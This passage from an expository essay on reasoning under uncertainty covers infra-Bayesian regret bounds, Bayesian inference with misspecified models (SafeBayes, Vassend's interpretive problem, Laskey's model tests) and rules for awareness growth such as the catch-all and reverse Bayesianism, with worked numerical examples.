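Economists have another way to avoid the reversal. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) describes a result by Epstein and Schneider, who showed that updating each member separately is consistent if the credal set is *rectangular*. This means that the set includes every combination of one member's probabilities for the possible reports with another member's probabilities given each report. In the urn example, the player would have to combine "there are no yellow balls" with "if the ball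 isn't yellow, it is certainly red". This gives a distribution in which red is certain, although the player knows that only a third of the balls are red. Including it lowers the black-or-yellow ticket's worst case to 0, so the player chooses red-or-yellow from the start. The choice is now consistent, but red-or-yellow guarantees only 1/3, whereas black-or-yellow guaranteed 2/3 under the original set.

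### What the agent can learn

So far the agent has had one incomplete hypothesis. If it has many and doesn't know which are true, it needs to learn from experience. In a simplified example from Kosoy, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day to reduce waiting times. The residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is constant, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing, and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

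The city may never learn to predict the division, even if it learns the total. Kosoy therefore compares the city's reward with a modest standard, the best average it could get if it knew the true hypothesis and the drivers always behaved in the worst way that hypothesis allows. The city's *regret* is the amount by which its total reward falls short of this standard. Kosoy proves that an algorithm can keep the expected regret after N days proportional to √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per day is then roughly proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks to about a tenth when the number of days grows a hundredfold.

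Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, develop a more general theory. In each of T rounds, an agent chooses an action, makes an observation, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of distributions over observations. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set in every round and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The regret for a hypothesis is

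T × (the best reward per round that the hypothesis guarantees) − (the expected total reward)

in the worst environment that satisfies the hypothesis.

Their algorithm makes forecasts with a prediction market like the one in Kosoy's earlier forecasting method, with a bettor for each hypothesis. With a million hypotheses, the total forecasting error relative to a true hypothesis has a 99% chance of staying below about 19, however many rounds there are. (The error in each round is half the distance measure that Rathmanner and Hutter used.)

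Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an action earns at least 0.7, the action always earns 0.8, and the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but could lead the agent to choose badly. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates. This keeps the total overestimate over T rounds below about 4.7 × √T, again with 99% probability. Over a million rounds, that is less than 0.005 per round on average.

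The agent also has to decide when to explore. Appel and Kosoy adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures the conflict between getting rewards and gaining information. Roughly, it is how much the agent might lose, even with its best randomised choice, if the true hypothesis were one that its actions could hardly distinguish from its current forecast. If good enough forecasts are possible, and this loss shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of the remaining discrepancy between hypothesis and forecast, then regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1, so average regret goes to zero. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every such power of the discrepancy, no algorithm can achieve such a bound on regret.

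One result concerns tasks that come in episodes, such as repeated attempts to reach a destination, where the hypothesis specifies only a set of probability distributions for the state that follows each action. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret, or total shortfall, is at most about √(H²S³AT), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on the average shortfall per episode falls tenfold, while the earlier one falls less than fivefold.

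The new bound can still be weak in practice. For a task with ten states, five actions and ten steps, it is √(500,000 × T). The guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1 in this setting, so the bound is uninformative for about the first half a million episodes.

These results replace realizability with the weaker assumption that at least one of the agent's incomplete hypotheses is true. They also assume that the agent knows how its rewards depend on its actions and observations, and that the same hypothesis applies afresh in every round or episode, so the agent can recover from its mistakes. If a wrong action could permanently rule out high rewards, the agent might take it before learning to avoid it.

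The prediction market also doesn't use the update rule from the urn example. Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms probably matter more in practice than an elegant update rule. The rule gives a way to carry out a plan consistently, but the regret bounds depend on the learning algorithm.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Its only hypothesis is that in each round the first lever pays 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. It keeps doing so even if the first lever has paid more often for a thousand rounds, because its hypothesis allows the probabilities to change at any time. If the true probabilities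 stay at 70% and 40%, the agent will always earn 0.3 less per round on average than it would with the first lever.

They also tested the agent in simulated worlds that might contain a trap. One lever paid 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying lever sometimes cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents assigned this a prior probability. The results for Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected reward were as follows:

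| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent against a badly wrong prior but made it lose a lot of reward when the world was usually safe. In a safe world, the better lever yields 0.4 more reward per pull, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse lever 99 times. The Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did at least as well in both settings. The experiment therefore supports the worst-case rule only for agents with good reason to distrust their priors.

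The update rule doesn't require this pessimism. An agent that judged options by their best case could keep the same constants and be just as consistent. Kosoy replies that worst-case reasoning provides guarantees. If the hypothesis is true and an option's worst expected reward is 0.4, the agent can count on an expected reward of at least 0.4, whereas knowing that the best is 0.8 doesn't guarantee any minimum.

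Proponents also reply that the stubborn agent in the example needs more hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis must eventually do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the agent uses such an algorithm and also considers the hypothesis "the first lever pays at least 60% of the time in every round". If the lever actually pays 70% of the time, the agent's average must approach at least 0.6. How cautious the agent is in the long run therefore depends largely on which hypotheses it considers.

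An agent can still choose between plans when one of its hypotheses is very pessimistic. It can spread ordinary credence over incomplete hypotheses and value each plan by averaging its worst-case values under those hypotheses, weighted by credence. Suppose it gives 95% credence to a hypothesis about the levers and 5% to "anything could happen, including a meteor strike". If every plan is worth 0 in the worst case under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis adds nothing to any plan's value and the agent can ignore it. The meteor becomes a problem only if the agent doesn't assign it a probability and puts it in one set with all the other possibilities. The worst case then always involves a meteor, and the agent's choices depend on what would be best if one struck.

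### Payoffs in branches that never happened

The update also makes an agent's present choice depend on payoffs that are no longer possible. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs about the Ellsberg urn, both learn that the ball isn't yellow, and both can now bet $1 on red or black. The first would have won $1 if the ball had been yellow, and the second would have won nothing. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, the first person bets on black, as before. For the second person, the constants are all zero. Before rescaling, the worst case is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so this person bets on red.

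A Bayesian can tell someone else how probable black is without mentioning any prizes, but an infra-Bayesian's updated state combines beliefs with stakes, so it is partly a record of a plan. Defenders can reply that carrying out the plan requires this combination. If the first person ignored what yellow would have paid and switched to red, the guaranteed value of their whole plan would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

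Branches that don't happen can also matter because other people respond to plans. adamShimi gives the example of a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people offers a lift if the traveller agrees to pay on reaching the city. Once there, the traveller would be better off not paying. But the driver would recognise a person who reasons that way and leave them in the desert, so the traveller is better off being someone who keeps the promise.

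The practical difficulty of calculating the constant is harder to answer. In the urn example it takes a single multiplication, but in a long series of decisions, every observation rules out an enormous number of futures, and the agent needs to know what its plan would have earned in all of them. That is close to the complete planning that Savage called ridiculous. adamShimi notes that infra-Bayesianism leaves open how to calculate these values. The agent can skip the calculation if the constant is the same for every distribution in the set, but it may not know that without doing some of the calculation.

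### Choosing and computing with the hypotheses

A more specific hypothesis gives stronger guarantees but is more likely to be false. At the extreme, the hypothesis that anything could happen is always true but guarantees almost nothing. Proponents suggest starting with complete hypotheses that are too complicated to use, weighted by simplicity, and replacing each with a simpler incomplete one that still contains it. It is then enough for one of the simpler hypotheses to be true. This doesn't settle which details to drop, and Kosoy has said that it isn't yet clear which types of infradistribution a learning agent needs. Types that make it easy to combine hypotheses may differ from those that allow fast algorithms.

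Computation is also a problem. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of each set, as in the table for the urn, and the update never adds corners, but a set can start with a great many. If 20 independent events each have a probability known only to lie within some interval, there are 2²⁰ combinations of endpoints, or about a million. Their program handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions in which no state carries over from one round to the next.

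Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes has a better regret bound than earlier methods, but it isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a regret bound proportional to √T, with a factor polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. A polynomial-time method exists for the related problem of learning two-player games, but it requires the agent to observe its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider this requirement unnatural here, because the opponent stands for whatever the agent's hypotheses leave out.

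## Hypotheses known to be false

The infra-Bayesian guarantees require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, though that hypothesis may leave a great deal open. Scientists often can't meet that condition. They fit straight lines to relationships they know are not straight, and compare models whose assumptions they know are false. Statisticians call a problem *M-closed* if one of the models under consideration is true (so realizability holds) and *M-open* if none of them is. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits the term *M-open* to Bernardo and Smith. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that generates the data.

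People can still apply Bayes' rule in an M-open problem, but it is less clear what the resulting probabilities mean.

### The closest hypothesis wins

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, a 50% chance of heads and an 80% chance, and starts with equal credence in each. If 140 of the first 200 tosses land heads, the odds in favour of 80% are

(0.8/0.5)¹⁴⁰ × (0.2/0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 50,000

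The reasoner is now 99.998% confident in a false hypothesis because that hypothesis is closer to the truth in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another name for the relative entropy from the Judy Benjamin problem.

The divergence here is the average extra logarithmic penalty for forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For the 50% hypothesis it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for the 80% hypothesis it is 0.028. Each toss therefore adds 0.054 on average to the logarithm of the odds. After 200 tosses the expected total is 10.8, which corresponds to odds of about 50,000 to 1.

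Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains his result for independent observations from a single source: if exactly one hypothesis has the smallest divergence from the truth, the posterior concentrates on it as the data accumulate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much larger classes of hypotheses.

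These theorems have conditions. When a model is correct, it is usually enough that the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where giving some weight to every neighbourhood of the closest false hypothesis is not enough. People's actions can also affect the data they see, so which hypothesis is closest may depend on what they do. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that in that case Berk's result describes what people will believe if their behaviour settles down, but doesn't determine whether it will.

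### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

Suppose the reasoner can buy tickets that pay $1 if the next toss lands heads. The reasoner values each ticket at 80 cents, but it is worth 70. If tickets cost 60 cents, the error is harmless because buying is the right choice anyway. If they cost 75 cents, the reasoner loses an average of 5 cents per ticket, and more tosses will never correct the mistake.

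The closest hypothesis in Kullback–Leibler divergence may also be a poor choice for the purpose at hand. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time and the two hypotheses are "always heads" and "fair". The first tail reduces the credence in "always heads" to zero, and the reasoner forecasts 50% from then on. Yet someone who simply wanted to guess each toss would do far better with "always heads". Jewson traces this sensitivity to the logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the probability of what happened approaches zero. One remedy is to replace the penalty with a different loss and use

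posterior ∝ prior × exp(−total loss)

If each wrong guess has a loss of 1, a single tail adds only 1 to the total loss of "always heads". But the scale of the loss is arbitrary, and doubling every loss makes the reasoner more confident without changing which hypothesis is best.

A misspecified model can also give the right estimate with the wrong margin of error. Suppose a machine records each of 100 fair coin flips twice, as in the repetition rule. Someone who treats the 200 records as independent flips with an unknown bias will estimate the bias correctly on average, but their 95% interval will contain the true value only about 83% of the time. More data narrows the interval but does not raise its coverage to 95%.

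A standard correction is to raise the likelihood to a power, called the *learning rate*:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

An η of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and an η of 0 means the reasoner never learns anything. In the example, an η of 1/2 correctly counts each record as half a flip. But as Jewson notes, a single learning rate can't generally correct the margins of error for every parameter in a model. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) also concludes that generalised Bayesian methods do not fully solve this problem.

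### Grünwald and van Ommen's inconsistency result

Misspecification can also make a reasoner very confident for no good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, imagine someone who considers only a 20% and an 80% chance of heads when the coin is actually fair. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 55 of 100 tosses land heads, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. In 100 tosses, a fair coin has a 37% chance of producing odds at least this extreme in favour of either hypothesis.

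A false hypothesis that is closer to the truth than its rivals can still need more data to pull ahead than a true one would. In the earlier example, where the coin lands heads 70% of the time, there is about a 12% chance of getting 132 heads or fewer in 200 tosses, and the 50% hypothesis then has the higher posterior probability even though it is the worse one. If the 80% hypothesis were true, the chance of getting so few heads would be about three in a million. With many hypotheses, some bad one is much more likely to be ahead by luck.

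Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated the problem in ordinary linear regression. They simulated an output that depended on four inputs and applied Bayesian inference to a series of models with up to 50 inputs. All the models assumed that the noise level was the same for every data point. But about half the points were "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero, and the rest were noisier than average. The model with four inputs contained the true relationship, so only its assumption about noise was false.

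The posterior nevertheless favoured models with far too many inputs. With samples of up to about 100, the expected squared error was roughly three times that of the best available model. The Bayesian eventually recovered, but more slowly when there were 100 possible inputs, and the simulations suggest that with infinitely many inputs recovery would never happen. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that permanent failure is possible in a more artificial problem. When the assumption about noise was correct, extra inputs did no harm.

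The failure occurs because a Bayesian predicts with a mixture of models. The complicated models nearly agree where all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average gives a narrow predictive distribution at the easy points and a wider one at the others. No single model on the list can do this, since each has constant noise. The mixture gets an excellent logarithmic score even though the individual models predict badly. Someone who cares only about that score has no reason to abandon Bayes' rule here, but the same posterior gives poor estimates of the relationship and understates their error.

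Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, *SafeBayes*, uses the data to choose a learning rate. For each candidate rate, it takes the observations in order and calculates the expected penalty for predicting each one with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total penalty. Drawing a single hypothesis removes the advantage of mixing, so a rate scores well only if the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that are good individually. In a version of the experiment with curves, the method chose a rate of about 0.4 for 100 data points. That rate would reduce the million-to-one odds in the coin example to 256 to one.

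SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was correct, and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to be "evil", and that it is not yet clear how often real data cause the same problem. The problem can't arise in this form if the class of models is convex. For a single toss, the biases between 20% and 80% form such a class. For regression, a convex class would have to allow noise of almost any shape, which is impractical.

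Mixing hypotheses can also be useful in itself. A forecaster who gives the 50% hypothesis a weight of one third and the 80% hypothesis two thirds will forecast exactly 70%. Updating by Bayes' rule moves the weights away from these values as evidence accumulates. *Stacking*, a statistical method for M-open problems, selects the weights whose combined forecasts best predict observations held back from the fitting. Here it would give weights close to one third and two thirds, but these weights don't measure how probable each hypothesis is.

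### What could the probability mean?

The axioms of probability require anyone who knows a hypothesis is false to give it a probability of zero. Yet scientists routinely give such hypotheses positive probabilities. *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend, 2016) calls this conflict the *interpretive problem*.

Only some false models cause this problem. Suppose someone weighs an object and assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve, which is only roughly right. The object still has a mass, so "there is a 50% chance that it weighs 2 kilograms" makes sense, although the 50% may be inaccurate. But suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the relationship between air pressure and rainfall. If the real relationship is curved, it has no single true slope. The family trees that linguists compare have the same problem, because they show languages splitting instantly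 and never influencing each other again.

One solution is to give the probability to a different claim, such as "80% is the better of the two hypotheses". Vassend's *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), which develops the argument further, objects that this claim doesn't predict anything and so has no likelihood. In the coin example, the claim is a coarse hypothesis. The 80% hypothesis has the smaller divergence whenever the true chance of heads is above about 66%, so the claim needs within-cell weights for all the biases in that range. Someone who started with every bias equally probable would give the claim a probability of about 87% after 140 heads in 200 tosses, which is odds of about 7 to 1 rather than 50,000 to 1.

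Interpreting the probability as the chance that a hypothesis is approximately true doesn't help, because several hypotheses can be approximately true at once, whereas Bayes' rule requires them to be mutually exclusive. Physicists, for example, use both a liquid-drop model and a shell model of the atomic nucleus, although the two are inconsistent. If each had more than a 50% chance of being approximately true, treating them as mutually exclusive would give a total probability above 100%.

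Vassend proposes interpreting the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. He insists that this probability applies to the hypothesis itself, which keeps its ordinary likelihood, and not to a separate claim about closeness. Background knowledge can still guide the prior. For instance, if rainfall isn't very sensitive to air pressure, steep lines are unlikely to be closest. But the two calculations for the coin give very different numbers, so it is hard to see why anyone's odds that 80% is closest should be 50,000 to 1.

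The philosopher Jan Sprenger's reading fits this number better. He takes the probability to be conditional on the supposition that one of the hypotheses is true. If the coin's chance of heads had to be 50% or 80%, the data would favour 80% by 50,000 to 1. Vassend objects that people need some way to decide what would follow from a false supposition, which usually means asking which possible worlds are most like the actual one. He shows that any ranking of worlds by similarity yields a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so Sprenger's reading still requires a definition of closeness.

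Someone who has measured the distance to a shop as 520 metres may still tell a visitor, "The shop is 500 metres away," which is false if taken exactly. On Vassend's reading, the sentence gets a high probability if the alternatives are 400 and 600 metres, but almost none if 520 is added. If the only alternative were 5,000 metres, 500 would be the closest even for a shop two kilometres away, so the closest hypothesis may not be close enough for a visitor on foot. On Sprenger's reading, the speaker has to suppose that the distance is exactly 400, 500 or 600 metres. That would most plausibly be true if the measurement was off by 20 metres, which again favours 500.

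### Degrees of truth

Some critics of Bayesian epistemology go further and argue that people reason mainly with models, not isolated propositions, and that a model can be more or less true. "The shop is 500 metres away" would then be nearly true if the distance is 520 metres and less true if it is 600. On this view, the probability that a model is simply true is the wrong thing to measure.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that the 20-metre error in this example is a distance, not a degree of truth. They treat the rest of the problem as uncertainty about what the speaker meant. An ordinary Bayesian model can represent this uncertainty with a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly. Suppose the visitor is 70% confident that the speaker meant "within 50 metres" and 30% confident that they meant "within 10 metres". If the distance is 520 metres, there is a 70% chance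 that what the speaker meant is true. Latent variables can also represent other ambiguities, such as whether the distance is along the road or in a straight line.

The critics answer that there may be no fact about what the speaker meant, since most people who mention a distance have never chosen a margin of error. The defenders accept this but say that a latent variable can remain uncertain even for someone who knows every physical fact, because probability theory does not require each variable to match something in the world.

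In a later clarification, the critics' side shifted its emphasis from degrees of truth to the claim that models should be the basic units of reasoning. It conceded that most formal theories of degrees of truth seem useless. It also argued that vagueness can't be a kind of uncertainty, because uncertainty obeys the laws of probability and vagueness doesn't. Suppose "the shop is 500 metres away" is 90% true, but the shop is in fact no nearer than a bench 510 metres away. Anything 500 metres away is certainly nearer than the bench. If the 90% were a probability, "the shop is nearer than the bench" would therefore have to be at least 90% probable, even though it is false.

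The defenders rightly reply that no single meaning of "500 metres" makes both premises of this argument true. The first premise is false if it means exactly 500, and the second is false if it means "within 50 metres". A Bayesian who keeps track of the meaning therefore never reaches the false conclusion.

Latent variables help less with false models. "The coin lands heads 80% of the time" isn't ambiguous, and neither is a straight line fitted to rainfall data. People can sometimes replace such a model with a looser one that might be true, such as "about 500 metres, give or take 30". But a hypothesis about errors usually includes false assumptions of its own, such as that the errors follow an exact bell curve. Degrees of truth apply directly to these cases, but the critics have not supplied rules for updating degrees of truth or using them to make decisions.

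### Searching among small models

A reasoner who relies on simplified models also needs a way to choose among them. Savage had no rules for choosing a small world. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, treats the choice as a search. She imagines an agent who would like to average the forecasts of many models but can work with only two at a time.

In each round, the agent forecasts with her current model and picks another at random. She multiplies each model's prior by the likelihood of all the data so far and keeps the model with the higher product. Laskey proves that if there are finitely many models, one of them is true, and the search visits every model infinitely often, then the agent's forecasts converge to those of the true model. The difference between her forecasts and those of the full mixture also becomes negligible. This holds even if the chance of visiting the true model in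 any round is tiny. If the search usually tries models similar to the current one, the agent will make small revisions for long periods and occasionally a large jump, which Laskey compares to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions.

Whenever the agent considers a new model, the procedure requires her to calculate how well it would have predicted everything she has ever seen. Laskey suggests that the procedure is more realistic for someone choosing between human advisers, who can each keep a record of their own forecasts.

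An agent with less memory can compare two models over a trial period and then forget the results, but she never settles permanently on the truth. Suppose the true model gives heads a 70% chance, its rival gives 50%, and their priors are equal. The rival ends up with the higher posterior probability in about 35% of 10-toss trials and about 2% of 100-toss trials. Longer trials make the agent less likely to drop a good model, but they also keep her with a bad one for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them.

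If every hypothesis is false, the agent with full memory eventually settles on the one with the best average logarithmic score, provided these averages converge. Berk's theorem identifies the same hypothesis. In the coin example, she would settle on the 80% hypothesis.

### Detecting a bad model from inside

A model that is usually adequate can fail badly in a particular case. A medical program, for example, may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease isn't on its list. Laskey (1991), in *Conflict and Surprise*, considers a small model that rests on assumptions with a small probability ε of being false. After some evidence e, the odds that they are false become

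ε/(1 − ε) × P(e | assumptions false) / P(e | assumptions true)

Suppose the prior probability ε that a small model's assumptions are false is 1%. If the evidence is a thousand times more probable when they are false, that probability rises to 91%. But the reasoner usually can't calculate this, having used the small model to avoid working out what happens when its assumptions fail.

Laskey's solution is to compare the model with a *straw model*, a simple alternative that nobody believes but that may fit the evidence better when the real model fails. For a medical program, the straw model might treat all the symptoms as unrelated. If it fits a patient better than the real model does, the combination of symptoms probably doesn't match any disease on the list. False alarms are rare because, if the real model is correct, the chance that a straw model chosen in advance makes the evidence more than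 2ᴷ times as probable as the real model does is below 2⁻ᴷ, or less than one in a thousand when K is 10. No corresponding limit applies to how often a straw model will miss a real failure.

Grünwald and van Ommen's regression had a similar warning sign. After about 90 observations, the mixture had beaten the best single model by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the Bayesian's own prior.

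In *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning* (1992), Laskey describes a way to test a model without an alternative model, by comparing the average logarithmic score of its forecasts with the average expected if the model were true. For the 80% hypothesis, the expected average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. With 140 heads in 200 tosses, the actual average is −0.64, about three standard errors lower. These data are therefore strong evidence that the hypothesis is wrong, even though they favour it over its rival by 50,000 to 1.

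The test cannot detect a coin's bias under the 50% hypothesis, because every toss has the same logarithmic score and the average always matches the expected value. The test can also miss a false assumption about how observations are related if the reasoner has estimated the model's probabilities from the same data. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a machine records each flip twice, and the reasoner fits a model that treats every record as an independent flip with a 70% chance of heads. The average score for each pair of records then matches its expected value, even though the two records are always identical.

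Laskey's remedy is to score different cases separately. When the first record in a pair is heads, the second always is too, so its score is always ln 0.7 = −0.36, compared with an expected average of −0.61 under the model. The discrepancy suggests adding a link between the two records. With many such comparisons, some will look suspicious by chance even if the model is correct. Laskey therefore uses the pattern of discrepancies to guide the search for a better model.

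## Adding possibilities that were not foreseen

Laskey's tests can show that a model is wrong, but they don't supply a better one. If a patient's disease isn't on a medical program's list, conditioning can't add it. Romanovskiy (2022) explains in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* that the hypotheses already on the list have a total credence of 1, which leaves 0 for a new one, and conditioning on evidence can't raise a credence of 0.

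Philosophers and economists use the term *awareness growth* for coming to conceive of a new possibility. The term covers different situations. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, distinguishes being able to entertain a possibility from paying attention to it. A member of an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo cannot wonder where kangaroos live, whereas someone choosing a restaurant may just have forgotten the Mexican place nearby.

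*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) distinguishes two ways awareness can grow. Suppose a woman knows that her local cinema is showing one foreign film tonight. She thinks it will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Her awareness grows by *refinement* if she realises that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, because each of the four possibilities then splits in two. It grows by *expansion* if she instead realises that the film might be a drama, because she gains two possibilities, a French drama and a German one, that were not part of any she had considered.

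### The catch-all

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that reasoners should prepare for new hypotheses by including a *catch-all* in their list, the hypothesis "something I have not thought of". When they add a new hypothesis, they can then move credence to it from the catch-all.

The difficulty arises when evidence comes in. Suppose a doctor gives malaria a credence of 54%, typhoid 36%, and the catch-all 10%. A blood test then gives a result that occurs in 20% of malaria patients and 5% of typhoid patients. Bayes' rule also needs the probability of this result if the patient has a disease the doctor hasn't thought of. Call it x. The new credence in malaria is

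0.54 × 0.20 / (0.54 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.10 × x)

The probability of malaria is 86% if x is 0 and 48% if x is 1. The odds of malaria against typhoid are 6 to 1 whatever x is, but the doctor can't say how probable either disease is.

The catch-all is an especially awkward coarse hypothesis. To give "between 50% and 75%" a likelihood, a reasoner has to weight a range of biases that are easy to describe, but nobody can describe diseases they haven't thought of, let alone weight them. Many philosophers think the catch-all's prior is just as arbitrary, since nothing seems to favour 10% over 1% or 30%. Romanovskiy concludes that anyone who includes a catch-all should give it neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood.

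De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the catch-all. On the orthodox view, logic or metaphysics fixes the set of all possibilities, so the set can't expand when someone has a new idea. Someone who expects a wrapped book to be a novel or a collection of poems, and then thinks of short stories, has split the catch-all "neither a novel nor poems". All awareness growth is then refinement, which means learning to draw finer distinctions.

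Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can grasp such a catch-all, because it is supposed to contain everything in the full set of possibilities except the known ones, and people have no access to the full set. They accept that someone may have a credence in a vague proposition such as "some other disease", but they deny that rationality requires it. Even if de Canson is right about where new possibilities come from, the doctor still needs a value for x to interpret a test result that arrives before anyone has thought of the right disease.

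### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that doesn't need a catch-all. Under their rule, when someone becomes aware of a new hypothesis, their credences in the old ones should stay in the same ratio. Suppose the doctor has no catch-all and starts with 0.6 for malaria and 0.4 for typhoid. A colleague mentions dengue fever, and the doctor decides to give it 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so malaria gets 0.48 and typhoid 0.32.

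Karni and Vierø call the rule *reverse Bayesianism*, because conditioning would undo the change. If a test later rules out dengue, dividing the other two credences by 0.8 brings malaria back to 0.6 and typhoid back to 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much credence dengue should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice.

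Supporters see the rule as the natural counterpart of conditioning, which also preserves the ratios between surviving possibilities. If the woman at the cinema thought the film was twice as likely to be in German as in French, realizing that it might be a drama seems to give her no reason to change that ratio. Steele and Stefánsson state the rule for incompatible *basic propositions*, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without a restriction like this, the rule would also apply to "malaria" and "not malaria". Their probabilities always add up to 1, so preserving their ratio would keep the probability of malaria at 0.6 however many new diseases the doctor hears of.

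### When the newcomer bears on the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. Suppose he at first gives 80% to an affair and 20% to a dinner between friends. Someone then points out that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, and he changes his probabilities to 48% for an affair, 12% for dinner and 40% for the party. The odds that the two are lovers and not just friends have fallen from 4 to 1 to slightly below even, because they are just friends in the new explanation too.

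The man's credences in the two original explanations are still in a ratio of 4 to 1. A defender of the rule could adopt a weaker principle instead, which Steele and Stefánsson call *Awareness Rigidity*. It requires people to keep their old credences supposing that one of the old possibilities is true. The man satisfies it, since 0.48 / 0.60 is still 80%.

This principle has trouble with refinement, because the old possibilities already cover everything and so the old credences cannot change under it. Suppose the woman at the cinema thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely, and then realises that the dialogue might be easy or hard. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she is 80% confident that the dialogue will be easy. She also thinks that 70% of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, and 30% of films with hard dialogue. Her credence in a thriller should then be 0.8 ×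 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, not 50%.

One reply is that she should have worked this out before, so the example only shows her correcting a careless judgement. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have made the inference without the idea of easy and hard dialogue, which she lacked. Another reply is that the change happens in two steps. First she becomes aware of the distinction and keeps her old ratios, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that she doesn't learn anything in the second step. This seems right for the cinema, but it is less convincing for their example from physics, in which special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in different claims about the speed of light. Physicists came to accept the theory as well as becoming aware of it, so evidence could account for much of the change.

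Some defenders of the rule say instead that old sentences express new propositions once a person becomes aware of new possibilities. "They are just friends" would then mean something different after the man has thought of the party, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. This protects the rule, but it also means the rule applies to very little.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, presents a pair of cases that cause a deeper problem. In one, a guest in a shared flat hears singing from the shower. The guest thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest knows of, and then realises that there might be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then discover that some coins show Stonehenge instead. These are reasonable credences before and after:

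| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

In the flat example, the probabilities of the landlord and Bob keep their ratio, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. In the coin example, the probabilities of heads and tails keep their ratio, and the lion becomes less probable relative to heads. Yet the cases have the same structure, since the initial credences are the same and "tenant" was at first equivalent to "Bob", just as "tails" was to "lion". A rule based only on the old credences and the logical relations between propositions has to treat both cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

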